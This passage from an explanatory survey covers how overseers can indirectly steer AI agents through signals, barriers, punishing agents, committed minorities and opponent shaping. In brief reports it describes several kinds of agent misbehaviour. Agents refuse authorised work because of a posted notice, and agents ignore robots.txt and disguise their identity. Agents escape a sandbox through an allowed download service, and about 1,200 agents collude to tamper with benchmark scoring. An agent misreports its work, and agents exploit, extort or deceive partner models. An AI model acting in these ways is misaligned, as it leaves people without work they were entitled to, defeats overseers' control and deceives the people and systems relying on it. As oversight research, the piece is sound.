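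The best-studied signal is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated visitors may read. Compliance is voluntary. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock et al., 2025) tracked 130 self-identified bots over 40 days and tested three increasingly strict versions of the file on one site. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, so the file is least reliable for owners who want the tightest restrictions.

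AI companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents that fetch pages to answer a user's question. OpenAI argues that it may not, because a person started the search. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, logged visits by such agents to their own websites. Anthropic's agent had checked robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no such check by OpenAI's agent and none that they could trace to xAI's. No service waited when a site sent Retry-After, a standard request to come back later.

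A written notice can be enough to stop some agents. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. Their login details worked, so they could have continued. Some agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code stopped even when they had been told in the prompt that the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the notice more authority than the prompt.

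An overseer who runs the server can stop the agent by posting a notice there, but so can anyone else who can post there. Training agents to distrust what they read would protect them from false notices but might also make them ignore genuine ones. A notice therefore needs some proof of who posted it to be useful for oversight.

Signals can work better when agents that ignore them can be blocked. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group proposes a file that tells agents which actions a website allows, such as filling in a form. Website owners could then block only the agents that break the rules, instead of all agents. But they would first have to recognise those agents, which is not always possible. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's agent identified itself as an ordinary browser and that its requests came from more than a thousand networks.

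Barriers don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but they stop only what the overseer thought to block. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies competing language-model agents whose permissions are much broader than their assigned tasks. A control layer that blocked actions outside each agent's assignment prevented most of the harm when the task was achievable. But an agent could still disadvantage a rival by misreporting the state of its own work, which its permissions allowed.

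Capable agents may also get past a barrier. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI test environment had no direct internet access but reached another company's systems by exploiting a software download service they were allowed to use. A barrier that stops today's agents may therefore fail against later ones.

### What changed surroundings guarantee

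| | Environment shaping | Barriers | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | Agents that plan the best way to do a fixed task and show the user what they will do | Any agent that has no way past the barrier, whether or not it learns | Agents that notice the signal and tend to follow it |
| What does it ensure? | The harm does not increase and the agent can still do its task; a robust change also keeps the harm tolerable | The blocked action does not happen, but other harmful actions may | Nothing in any single case, though agents may choose the preferred option more often |
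| For how long? | Until the agent's policy or task changes; a robust change also survives a new route within the slack | While the barrier stands and no agent finds a way round it | Until the agent's model, settings or owner's policy changes |
| On what assumptions? | The harm is not safety-critical; the user knows the agent's policy, can measure the harm and can alter the surroundings | The overseer controls the barrier and knows what to block | The agent can tell the overseer's signals from other people's |

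## Steering an agent through other agents

An overseer that controls neither an agent's rewards nor its surroundings may still control some of the agents it interacts with. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) studies systems in which a designer controls only some of the agents and must get acceptable behaviour from all of them by programming the ones it controls.

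Their example is a warehouse. The designer builds the robots that run it, and other firms' robots come in to fetch equipment. Everyone follows a few rules, such as obeying traffic laws and putting tools back where they found them. Then a new firm, under pressure to deliver faster, programs its robot to ignore the rules. The robot saves time by not returning tools, and other robots fail at their tasks because the tools are missing.

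### Robots that punish

The designer can't reprogram the new robot, so it reprograms some of its own robots. These punishing agents follow the rules until they detect a robot breaking them. They then make that robot's payoff as low as possible, even if this lowers their own payoff. The designer hardwires this behaviour and makes sure everyone knows about it. A firm that expects to lose by cheating won't program its robot to cheat, so the punishers never have to punish anyone. The promise in the stag hunt likewise works without the overseer ever having to pay.

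Brafman and Tennenholtz model the warehouse as a long series of meetings, each between two robots drawn at random. In each meeting, each robot either follows the rules or cheats. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each robot does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

| The new robot's policy | Payoff from meeting a complier | Payoff from meeting a punisher |
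|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2 | 2 |
| Cheat | 10 | −5 |

A cheat earns 10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q on average if a share q of the robots it meets are punishers. Complying earns 2, so cheating earns less than complying once q exceeds 8/15, or about 53%. With one cheat among 100 robots, at least 53 of the other 99 would have to be punishers.

Harsher punishment reduces that number. Suppose a cheat earns b from a complier, a complying robot earns e, and punishers can hold a cheat's payoff down to w. Cheating then stops paying when

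q > (b − e) / (b − w).

If the punishers could hold the cheat to −30 instead of −5, 20% would be enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, in any two-player game, the punisher can inflict the harshest punishment by ignoring its own payoff and playing as if it gained whatever the cheat lost.

The share of punishers the overseer needs also depends on the rule. Suppose mutual compliance gives each robot 0 instead of 2. The average payoff is then the same under a second rule, in which one robot, picked at random, has priority and takes 10, while the other gives way and accepts −10. If the rule is mutual compliance, a cheat gains 10 from every complier it meets, and punishers must make up two-thirds of the population. Under the second rule, one-third is enough, because a robot with priority already gets the most it can and a robot that should give way gains only 5 by refusing.

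Punishing has drawbacks. In the original game, a punisher gets −5 from meeting a cheat, compared with 2 from meeting a complier. That is still better than the −10 it would get by complying with a cheat, so even a selfish robot would carry out this threat. In other games, the action that hurts the cheat most may hurt the punisher more than giving in would, which is why the hardwiring matters. Punishers are also harder to build, because they have to detect violations and switch to a second way of behaving. If a punisher mistakes a complier for a cheat, the complier gets −10 instead of 2.

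The model assumes for simplicity that every robot is equally likely to meet every other, that punishers never break down, and that cheats act alone. The new firm also has to work out what cheating will earn and care about the answer. The paper's second half replaces this calculating opponent with a learner that a controlled agent teaches. This method is an early relative of opponent shaping.

### Guiding one member of a team

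Punishment is suited to agents whose interests conflict, whereas agents that share a goal may only need help settling on one of several ways to reach it. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for such teams, in which the overseer guides a single agent and relies on the others to adapt. Its example is a game in which two logistics companies share a warehouse, and each can organise its stock to save space or to move items quickly.

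| | B saves space | B goes for speed |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 3, B gets 6 |
| A goes for speed | A gets 6, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither company randomises. In one, both save space, and in the other, both go for speed. If the overseer gets company A to save space, company B earns 9 by saving space and only 6 by going for speed, so it saves space too. Because this outcome is already an equilibrium of the game, neither company then has a reason to switch back, even if the overseer stops guiding A.

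Guidance of this kind fails in the prisoner's dilemma. If the overseer makes one robot comply no matter what, the other earns 10 by cheating it and 2 by complying. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium of a single meeting, so the overseer can't select it. Punishers respond to what the other robot has done, which changes what cheating earns over many meetings. This creates an equilibrium in which everyone complies, but it lasts only as long as there are enough punishers.

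The researchers predict whether guiding one agent will help by drawing a multi-agent influence diagram, a chart of who decides what, what they know at the time and what they want. It has separate symbols for chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows something the agent knows when it decides, and other arrows show what affects what. In a standard example, Alice wants to build a patio with a sea view, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the view. She could secretly poison the tree. Bob might notice it looks ill and call a tree doctor. When Alice decides whether to build, she knows whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

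A relevance graph keeps only the decisions. It has an arrow from one decision to another if an agent needs to know how the first is made to make the second well. Alice can't judge whether to build the patio without knowing when Bob would call a doctor, so an arrow runs from Bob's decision to hers. For the two logistics companies, arrows run both ways, forming a loop. Agents that learn separately often struggle with such loops, because each is adapting to a partner that is still changing. Guidance breaks the loop if it makes A's best choice independent of what B does. B then only has to learn the best reply to A.

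The theorem behind the method is weak. It proves that at least one form of guidance doesn't lower the chance of the desired outcome, but that is already true of giving no guidance. It also proves that a best form of guidance exists under certain technical conditions, but not how much it helps. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

### What happened when one agent had guidance

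In the experiments, a small neural network guided one agent. The network took in the agent's observations and a score for how well the agent was meeting an extra goal, and its output fed into the agent's decisions. Training rewarded this agent for both the team's task and the extra goal, but rewarded its teammates for the task alone. The network corrected the guided agent directly, so only the teammates were influenced indirectly.

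The first test used a particle environment, a simple two-dimensional world in which three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The guided agent's extra goal was to head for a particular landmark. The second test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give only a limited number of hints and have to play each of the five suits in ascending order. Here the extra goal was to follow a convention, such as "5 Save" or "The Chop". In "5 Save", a player warns a partner who holds a five, because each suit has only one. In "The Chop", a player discards the newest card that nobody has given a hint about.

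The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds and compared the method with several alternatives.

| Alternative | How the team with one guided agent compared |
|---|---|
| No guidance | Better at the task; agents that learned independently did about as well as agents trained together by standard methods |
| The extra reward alone, without the added network | Better at the task, and about as good at the extra goal |
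| Guidance for every agent | About as good at the task, and often better at the extra goal |
| LIIR and LAIES, two methods that give every agent additional rewards to help with the task | Better at the task |

The method also beat both no guidance and guidance for every agent in a four-player version of Hanabi, where coordination is harder.

Predictability seems to explain much of the benefit. The task lets any agent go to any landmark, but if one agent always heads for the same place, the others can plan around it. The choice of agent also matters. In a team with two ordinary agents and one that moved five times as fast, guiding an ordinary agent worked slightly better than guiding the fast one. The researchers suggest that the two ordinary agents had the most trouble coordinating with each other, and that guiding the fast one did little to help.

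The gains were smaller against stronger baselines. Guided teams generally beat unguided teams whose agents each had their own network, but unguided teams that shared one network often did about as well as guided teams. With IPPO, a common method for training agents independently, guidance towards The Chop made less difference.

Noise in the agents' observations caused clearer failures. The method coped with fairly strong noise, at a scale of 0.2, when it was present in both training and testing. But when noise was present only in testing, a scale of just 0.02 removed the method's advantage at following the convention, and its task performance was no better than that of an unguided team with a shared network. Noise of 0.05 in training alone also removed the advantage at following the convention, although the team still did better at the task. An overseer therefore can't assume that agents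 will still follow a learned convention after a small change in conditions.

These results are also weak evidence about another firm's robot. The teammates all wanted the task done and were learning alongside the guided agent, and the extra goal had to be compatible with the task. A robot with different goals or a frozen policy might not adapt at all. The method also requires an accurate influence diagram, which is hard to draw when the overseer doesn't know the agents' aims.

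### How many committed agents it takes

Guiding one company is enough to change company B's behavior because B has no other partner. Suppose ten companies share the warehouse, all going for speed, and meet in random pairs. If a share x of a company's partners save space, the company earns 3 + 6x by saving space and 5 + x by going for speed, so saving space is better only when x is above 40%. A single guided company makes up 11% of each other company's partners, so the others keep going for speed. The overseer has to guide four companies to pass the 40% threshold.

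In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied the same kind of threshold in groups of language models. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last few rounds. The groups settled on a shared letter even though nobody told the agents they belonged to a group.

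The researchers tested how firmly such a convention holds by starting with groups that had completely settled on one of two letters, then introducing committed agents that always picked the other. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent meetings ended in a match. Ashery and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the study lists how many committed agents this took. The "strong" letter is the one that groups of that model usually settled on when they started from scratch.

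| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For comparison, a similar experiment with people found a threshold of 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. The range for language models is much wider, so an overseer can't apply a threshold measured on one model to another. The language models tested are old, and the researchers ran each experiment only ten times, or three times for Llama 3.

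Testing agents individually would not have revealed which letter was strong. In 10,000 tries, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked the two letters almost equally often (5,079 and 4,921 times), yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on the same letter. The bias appeared only after agents had seen a few rounds of matches and mismatches. It also affects how long a new convention lasts. Most settled groups kept their letter with no committed agents present, but Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak letter immediately. An overseer who wanted them to keep it would have to leave the committed agents in the group.

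Later work found that the threshold depends on both the old convention and the new one. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues show that a small minority may be able to move a group from one convention to another when only a majority could move it back. Some changes were impossible for a committed group of any size. When a group resisted a direct change, committed agents could sometimes succeed by first promoting a third convention and then the one they wanted.

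### Who meets whom

In these experiments any agent could meet any other, as in the warehouse model, but real agents usually deal with some partners much more than others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed simulated agents on networks where they could meet only their neighbours. The agents used decision rules extracted from four language models, which made it practical to simulate large populations. The tests with committed agents used populations of 10,000, and the threshold was the smallest committed share that overturned the convention at least half the time.

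On the network with the most uneven connections, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most links, 16% when the researchers placed them at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. An overseer that can choose its agents' positions therefore needs far fewer of them.

Most of this difference seems to come from how often other agents meet the committed ones. The best-connected 2.5% of agents in that network have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they make up about 16% of the partners an agent meets. The least-connected 35% have four or five links each and make up about 17%. The three thresholds are nearly equal when measured by meetings instead of numbers of agents. The share q in the warehouse example is also a share of meetings. A hospital with one robot at the only lift may have more influence than a hospital with five robots in quiet corridors.

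An attacker who can add agents to a population, or take over a few well-connected ones, may also be able to overturn a convention that the overseer wants to keep. Passaro and colleagues found that, for most models, conventions were easier to overturn when agents were connected in a network than when any agent could meet any other. Tests in a fully mixed group could therefore make a convention look harder to overturn than it is.

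Letters are an easy case because no agent has a reason to prefer one, as long as its partner picks the same one. Committed agents only have to move the group from one equilibrium to another. Groups of agents can also coordinate on something harmful that they have a reason to keep doing. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on. The letter experiments don't show that a minority of well-behaved agents could have changed that group's behaviour.

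### How the target can escape

Controlled agents have no effect on a target that has no reason to respond to them. If a relevance graph has no arrow from the controlled agent's decision to the target's, the target can choose its best action without considering what the controlled agent will do. For example, two robots that deliver to different floors and never share a lift can each ignore the other's decisions.

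Even where agents are connected, their influence on one another can be too weak or too strong for a small group to steer the rest. *Approaching Bounded Rationality* describes a model in which each decision-maker on a grid is influenced by its neighbours. A committed minority has no effect when that influence is very weak, and almost none when it is very strong, because members of the majority then reinforce one another's choices. A small group can move the whole population only near a point between these extremes.

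Language models differ in how much they respond to a partner. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* reports discussions between pairs of agents that started with different opinions. The two opinions moved closer together for every model except Grok, whose agents stayed about as far apart. Smaller or less capable models tended to shift more. Most of the movement came in the first few rounds, and opinions usually drifted towards a point that depended on the topic. An overseer's agent may therefore gain little by arguing beyond the first few rounds, and the target may settle on a different position from the one the overseer wanted.

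Punishment also fails if the punishers don't notice the cheating. Suppose each punisher recognises a cheat with probability d and otherwise treats it as a complier. The cheat then earns 10 − 15qd, so qd has to exceed 8/15 to deter cheating. If d is 70%, punishers have to make up more than 76% of the robots the cheat meets. If d is 50%, a robot still does better by cheating even when every other robot is a punisher, because it earns 2.5. Better detection may therefore help the overseer more than additional punishers. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that punishers can watch other robots' meetings or hear how they went, but a robot that keeps a tool may leave no evidence of who took it.

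A cheat may also be able to choose which robots it meets. Suppose 60% of the robots are punishers, which is enough to deter cheating when meetings are random. A cheat that avoids half of its meetings with punishers meets three punishers for every four compliers. It then earns about 3.6 per meeting, so cheating is worthwhile again. The overseer should therefore publicise how many punishers there are but hide which robots they are. Cheats that work as a team could undermine this by telling one another which robots to avoid.

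Guidance towards a better equilibrium doesn't give the target this reason to stay away. In the logistics game, company B can earn 9 with a partner that saves space and at most 5 with one that chooses speed, so it would seek out the guided company. But the target will avoid a controlled agent if the overseer's preferred equilibrium gives the target less than it can get elsewhere.

### What controlled agents guarantee

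| | Punishing agents | One guided agent | A committed minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | Agents that maximise their expected payoff and know about the punishers | Agents that adapt to the guided agent and gain by coordinating with it | Agents that gain by matching their partners |
| What does it ensure? | Breaking the rule earns less on average than following it | The others' best replies lead to the preferred equilibrium, if the game already has one; the general theorem ensures no particular improvement | No general guarantee; in experiments, the group adopted the minority's convention above a threshold |
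| For how long? | While enough punishers remain and can detect violations | Possibly after the guidance ends, while the payoffs stay the same and the agents keep playing best replies | Possibly after the minority leaves, unless the group favours another convention or a rival minority overturns it |
| On what assumptions? | Meetings are random, punishers are reliable and cheats act alone | The overseer controls one agent, knows how the agents' decisions depend on each other and picks a goal compatible with the task | The overseer has measured the threshold for that model, pair of conventions and network |

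## Shaping what an agent learns from its training partners

A punishing agent deters a target that works out in advance how much it will lose by cheating. Many targets learn from experience instead, so each encounter affects both their current payoff and their later behavior. In the second half of their paper, Brafman and Tennenholtz put a controlled agent, the teacher, in the same environment as a learning agent, the student. The teacher can influence the student only through its own actions, for instance by standing in the way when the student heads in the wrong direction. It can't explain anything to the student or edit its program.

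### Teaching as a decision process

The teacher and student play the same game repeatedly, with two actions each, and the teacher wants the student to choose action 1. If the student's worst payoff from action 2 is higher than its best payoff from action 1, teaching cannot work. If the teacher has a move that gives action 1 the higher payoff, it can keep making that move. The prisoner's dilemma is the interesting case in between, where defecting always has the higher payoff in the current round.

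The teacher's task is a Markov decision process. The state is what the student has learned so far, the teacher's moves affect what the student learns next, and the teacher gets a reward of 1 whenever the student cooperates. Solving this process gives the best teaching policy and an upper limit on how much any partner could influence that student in that game. The limit depends on how the student learns.

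The first student in the experiments stored one value for each action and updated it after every round:

q_new = 0.9 × q_old + 0.1 × reward.

The student received a reward of 10 for mutual cooperation and −13 for cooperating alone, so one attempt at cooperation could move its estimate of cooperation's value from 0 to 1 or to −1.3. The student usually picked the action with the higher estimated value, and a setting called the temperature determined how often it tried the other one. Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the possible pairs of values into about 40,000 states and used 12 hours of computer time to find a near-optimal policy for the teacher. With this teacher, the student cooperated almost every time at low temperatures. At high temperatures it acted more randomly, and even the best teacher had limited influence.

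The second student also remembered the last round and cared about future rewards. The same calculation would have needed about 10¹⁸ states, so the teacher used tit-for-tat, which means cooperating if the student cooperated last time and defecting if it defected. Brafman and Tennenholtz estimate that this works when

a + b + γ(a + c) > c + d + γ(b + d),

where the student earns a = 10 if both cooperate, b = −13 if it cooperates alone, c = 13 if it defects alone and d = −6 if both defect. With γ = 0.9, the left side is 17.7 and the right side is −10.1. The student did learn to cooperate, nearly 100% of the time at temperatures above 3. If γ is zero, the comparison is −3 against 7, which helps explain why tit-for-tat did poorly with the first student. A student that ignores the future can't connect a punishment with the move that caused it. Tit-for-tat also lost its advantage when the second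 student explored less over time, and another ordinary learner then seemed to teach it better.

To use the best teaching policy, the teacher has to know the game, the student's learning rule and the student's current values. Tit-for-tat requires only the student's last move, but it doesn't work on every student.

### Choosing a policy for what happens after the update

Opponent shaping applies the same idea to learners in general. The "opponent" is any other learning agent, including a teammate. Suppose the controlled agent has policy θ and return V₁, and the target has policy φ and return V₂. A naive learner treats its partner as fixed and takes a small step towards a higher return:

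φ′ = φ + α ∇_φ V₂(θ, φ),

where α is the size of the step and ∇_φ V₂ is the direction in which the target's return rises fastest. An ordinary controlled agent would choose θ to raise V₁(θ, φ), its return before the target's update. A shaper chooses θ to raise V₁(θ, φ′), its return afterwards. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) splits the resulting gradient into two parts:

dV₁/dθ = ∂V₁/∂θ + (∂φ′/∂θ)ᵀ ∂V₁/∂φ′.

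The first part is the direct effect of the controlled agent's policy. The second is its effect through what the target learns.

The second part can reverse the choice. In a small example, two robots each earn 1 per round. A robot that cooperates loses 1, and its partner gains 3. The target currently cooperates half the time, and α is 0.1.

| Controlled agent's policy | Its return before the target's update | Target's cooperation after the update | Its return after the update |
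|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2.5 | 40% | 2.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.0 | 70% | 2.4 |

The target loses 1 each time it cooperates. It gets nothing back if its partner always defects, so it learns to cooperate less, but if its partner plays tit-for-tat, it gains 3 in the next round and learns to cooperate more. An agent that considers only its current return would defect, while a shaper would play tit-for-tat.

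The first well-known shaping method, LOLA (2018), calculates the target's next update directly. It requires assuming a particular learning rule, and it predicts only one update ahead. M-FOS (2022) treats the target's whole course of learning as a longer game, much as the embedded teacher does. SHAPER (2024) simplifies this by using a single neural network with a memory that carries over from one game to the next.

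### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these methods to language models. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and each chose its move by producing a single token. They played in runs of five games, each 20 rounds long. The target updated its policy after every game. The shaper updated only after all five, so it could learn how its moves affected the target's later behaviour. The shaper's prompt contained the previous round and a count of each outcome so far in the run. After training, each pair played 100 more games.

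| Game | Average reward for two naive learners | Shaper's reward | Target's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken, where going straight pays unless both do it | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

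In the first three games, the shaper exploited its partner almost completely. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the robot example, so if the shaper cooperates at rate q and the target at rate p, the shaper earns 1 − q + 3p and the target earns 1 − p + 3q. The target can always get at least 1 by defecting. Constant cooperation earns the target that much only if the shaper cooperates at least a third of the time, which limits the shaper's earnings to 3.67. The shaper earned 3.96, so the target can't have been playing its best reply.

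The training record suggests how this happened. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the target cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The target followed its own learning rule throughout and ended up earning a tenth of what it would have earned against another naive learner.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also used targets that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against all of them. Reversing the order of the actions in the prompt made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but presenting the payoffs as a table lowered the shaper's score to 3.50. Giving a naive learner a similar record of outcomes within each game did not help it in the prisoner's dilemma, so extra information alone doesn't explain the effect.

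This is good evidence that the method works on different starting policies, but not that one shaper can handle any target. The researchers trained a new shaper for each target and adjusted its training settings. They also used only one small model. An overseer facing another firm's agent might not get hundreds of practice runs with it.

Newer methods need less information about the target. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system called DUOS to find its own learning rule. Once deployed, it sees only its own payoffs and the moves in its games. In a prisoner's dilemma, DUOS raised a naive learner's cooperation from about half of all rounds to 93%, while itself cooperating in only 16%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy in place from the start, the learner ended up cooperating only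 14% of the time, so the influence came from the way DUOS changed its policy over time. In a more complex game where players collect coins on a grid, DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner and did no shaping.

### Shaping towards cooperation

Whether shaping helps the target depends on the shaper's objective. In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two naive learners settled on hare, while every run with a shaper settled on stag. The shaper pursued its own reward, which happened to be highest when both agents hunted stag.

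In the last game in the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the target's payoffs unchanged. The target learned to cooperate and earned nearly three times as much as before. An overseer could do the same with an agent it controls, without offering the target anything. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but the shaper would then do best by cooperating whatever the target did, so the target could defect without losing that cooperation.

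Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained agents to reciprocate. Their method, Advantage Alignment, reinforces actions that also help an agent's partner when the agent has been doing better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing worse. This corrects the trained agent directly, but that agent can then influence others indirectly.

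To test this, the researchers froze a trained agent and had a new model learn to maximise its own reward against it. The learner came to cooperate, because that was its best reply. When they instead froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, the learner found ways to exploit it. In a game where rock-paper-scissors hands determined how much each player valued some coins, the learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this.

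A frozen reciprocal agent can therefore teach cooperation, because reciprocity gives its partner a lasting reason to cooperate. DUOS's frozen policy failed to do this because it mostly defected. Reciprocity is also safer for an overseer that can't keep adjusting its agent. However, two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. Training also requires information about the other agents' rewards, which the finished agent doesn't need.

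### Training among varied partners

An agent trained with only one kind of partner may do badly with other kinds. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half the games were against other learning agents, and the rest were against simple agents with randomly chosen rules for when to cooperate. Nobody told the learners which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out during the game.

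The learners came to cooperate with one another, which Weis and colleagues trace to the variety of their training partners. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt within a game. Adapting leaves the agent open to extortion, because a partner can make cooperation the agent's best response and still take most of the gains. Other learners discover this and start to extort it. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces the result.

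The researchers checked the steps separately. They froze an adaptable agent and trained a second agent against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When they paired two extortioners, both moved towards cooperation. When they removed the simple partners from training, or told the agents who they were facing, the agents defected. Training with varied partners apparently helped because it forced the agents to keep adapting.

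These tests mostly used agents from the same training pool, so they provide little evidence about agents trained elsewhere. DUOS provides a slightly harder test, in which copies from separate training runs also learned to cooperate with each other, though they all used the same method. Piche and colleagues' reciprocal agents faced a wider range of partners. Cooperating with strangers is much safer for agents like these, which can also stop cooperating. In the coin game, they averaged 26 points against greedy agents, which got 30. Agents trained to maximise the group's total got only 17.5 against greedy agents, which got about 51.

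Partner variety may also be insufficient when a team shares a goal but has trouble coordinating. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained agents for Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together. They first built a varied pool of simulated teams, rewarding agents for actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. They then trained a model to recognise which of these teams a game in progress resembled. The final agent earned a bonus for moving play towards the style of a higher-scoring team. For example, if a game shifts from 30% resemblance to a team rated 0.9 and 70% to a team rated 0.3 to the reverse, its estimated quality rises from 0.48 to 0.72, and the bonus is based on the 0.24 increase.

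With partners played by GPT-5 mini in three different personalities, this agent's teams averaged 187 points, compared with 159 for the best method based on variety alone. Sheng and Paleja also recruited 30 people, of whom ten played alone with the agent and 20 played with it in pairs. In each group, the agent's teams did significantly better than both rival methods on one of three kitchen layouts. For people who played alone with the agent, that layout required a long chain of coordinated steps to get ingredients to the pot, and the scores were 251 points against 217 and 174 for the rival methods. The study did not measure whether people kept any new habits afterwards.

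### Are agents trained alone unlikely to cooperate?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem affects most AI development. Developers train models on fixed text, tune them against fixed reward models and test them on fixed benchmarks. Once deployed, the models interact with people, institutions and other AI systems that react to them. In the paper's example, reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Tables stay empty while hundreds of people can't get a meal, even though every system does what its designers asked.

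Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable agent couldn't reliably predict these reactions, because past data can't show how the world will respond to something new, others may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many possible combinations to model. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but they don't establish that the agent would be uncooperative, since people also cooperate without being able to predict one another very well.

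Experiments with simple games can test part of the claim. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models from several families greedy in all three of their games, even though the models trained with other agents. The learners in Weis and colleagues' experiments also defected when they trained only with each other. Training with other agents is therefore not enough to produce cooperation. The training also has to teach an agent how its partners respond to what it does.

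Some evidence also counts against the strongest form of the claim. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models of Piche and colleagues cooperated more before this training, when they had learned mainly from fixed data, than after it. GPT-OSS-120B was cooperative enough for others to exploit. However, *Coopshift* (2026) found that cooperation can be fragile in such models. It compared how models from successive stages of training played six games. Showing them 40 rounds of history instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points in models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and by about 11 in those that had also been through further alignment training.

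The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that training against a fixed world doesn't reliably produce cooperation that withstands selfish partners. Contracts restored cooperation among the models in CoopEval, so different training is not the only remedy. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" more broadly, to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, and two-player games can't settle questions about cooperation in that sense.

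### Does the lesson last?

An overseer would like the target to keep behaving well after the controlled agents leave. Brafman and Tennenholtz provide an early hint that this is possible. In one experiment, two agents pushed a block, and each preferred that the other push hard. The teacher pushed gently until the student had learned to push hard, then began pushing hard itself. The student could then have earned 6 by pushing gently instead of 3 by pushing hard, but when the teacher's switch was well timed, the student kept pushing hard most of the time. The student learned very slowly and probably tried pushing gently too rarely to discover that it now earned more. A student that explored more would be likely to stop pushing hard.

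The language-model experiments provide limited evidence, because Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each target only with the shaper it had trained with. The replay with DUOS's final policy doesn't show how a trained target behaves with a different partner either, because the learner started from its original policy rather than the cooperative one it had acquired.

The best evidence about later training is discouraging. Piche and colleagues' models began with some tendency to cooperate, but ordinary reinforcement learning removed it. The robot example shows why. If a target that always cooperates is then trained with partners that always defect, each update lowers its cooperation by 10 percentage points, so it stops cooperating after ten updates. If its new partners play tit-for-tat instead, it has no incentive to change.

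Freezing the target's policy would preserve what it has learned, but that isn't always desirable. A frozen agent that cooperates with everyone earns nothing from a partner that always defects. Frozen agents can also still be influenced, and Weis and colleagues showed that one can be extorted. An agent that adapts within a conversation can still respond to pressure, though the effect presumably ends when the agent loses the record of that conversation.

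### What shaping guarantees

| | Embedded teaching | Opponent shaping | Training among varied partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | Learners whose next state depends only on their current state and the latest round | Agents that keep learning from their encounters, mostly naive learners in the experiments | Agents that can adapt to a partner during a game |
| What does it ensure? | The most good behaviour that any teacher could get from that learner, which may still be little | No general guarantee; in experiments, the target moved towards whatever the shaper's reward favoured | No general guarantee; in experiments, the agents learned to cooperate with each other |
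| For how long? | While the teacher keeps following the best policy | Shown only while the pair trained or played together; likely to last longer if the behaviour still pays with new partners | Until later training or new partners reward something else |
| On what assumptions? | The teacher knows the game, the learning rule and the learner's current state, and can compute the best policy | The shaper meets the target over many updates, the target does not shape it in return, and the shaper's reward matches the overseer's aim | The overseer can choose the training partners, and they are varied enough to make the agent adapt |

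## How well people use indirect controls

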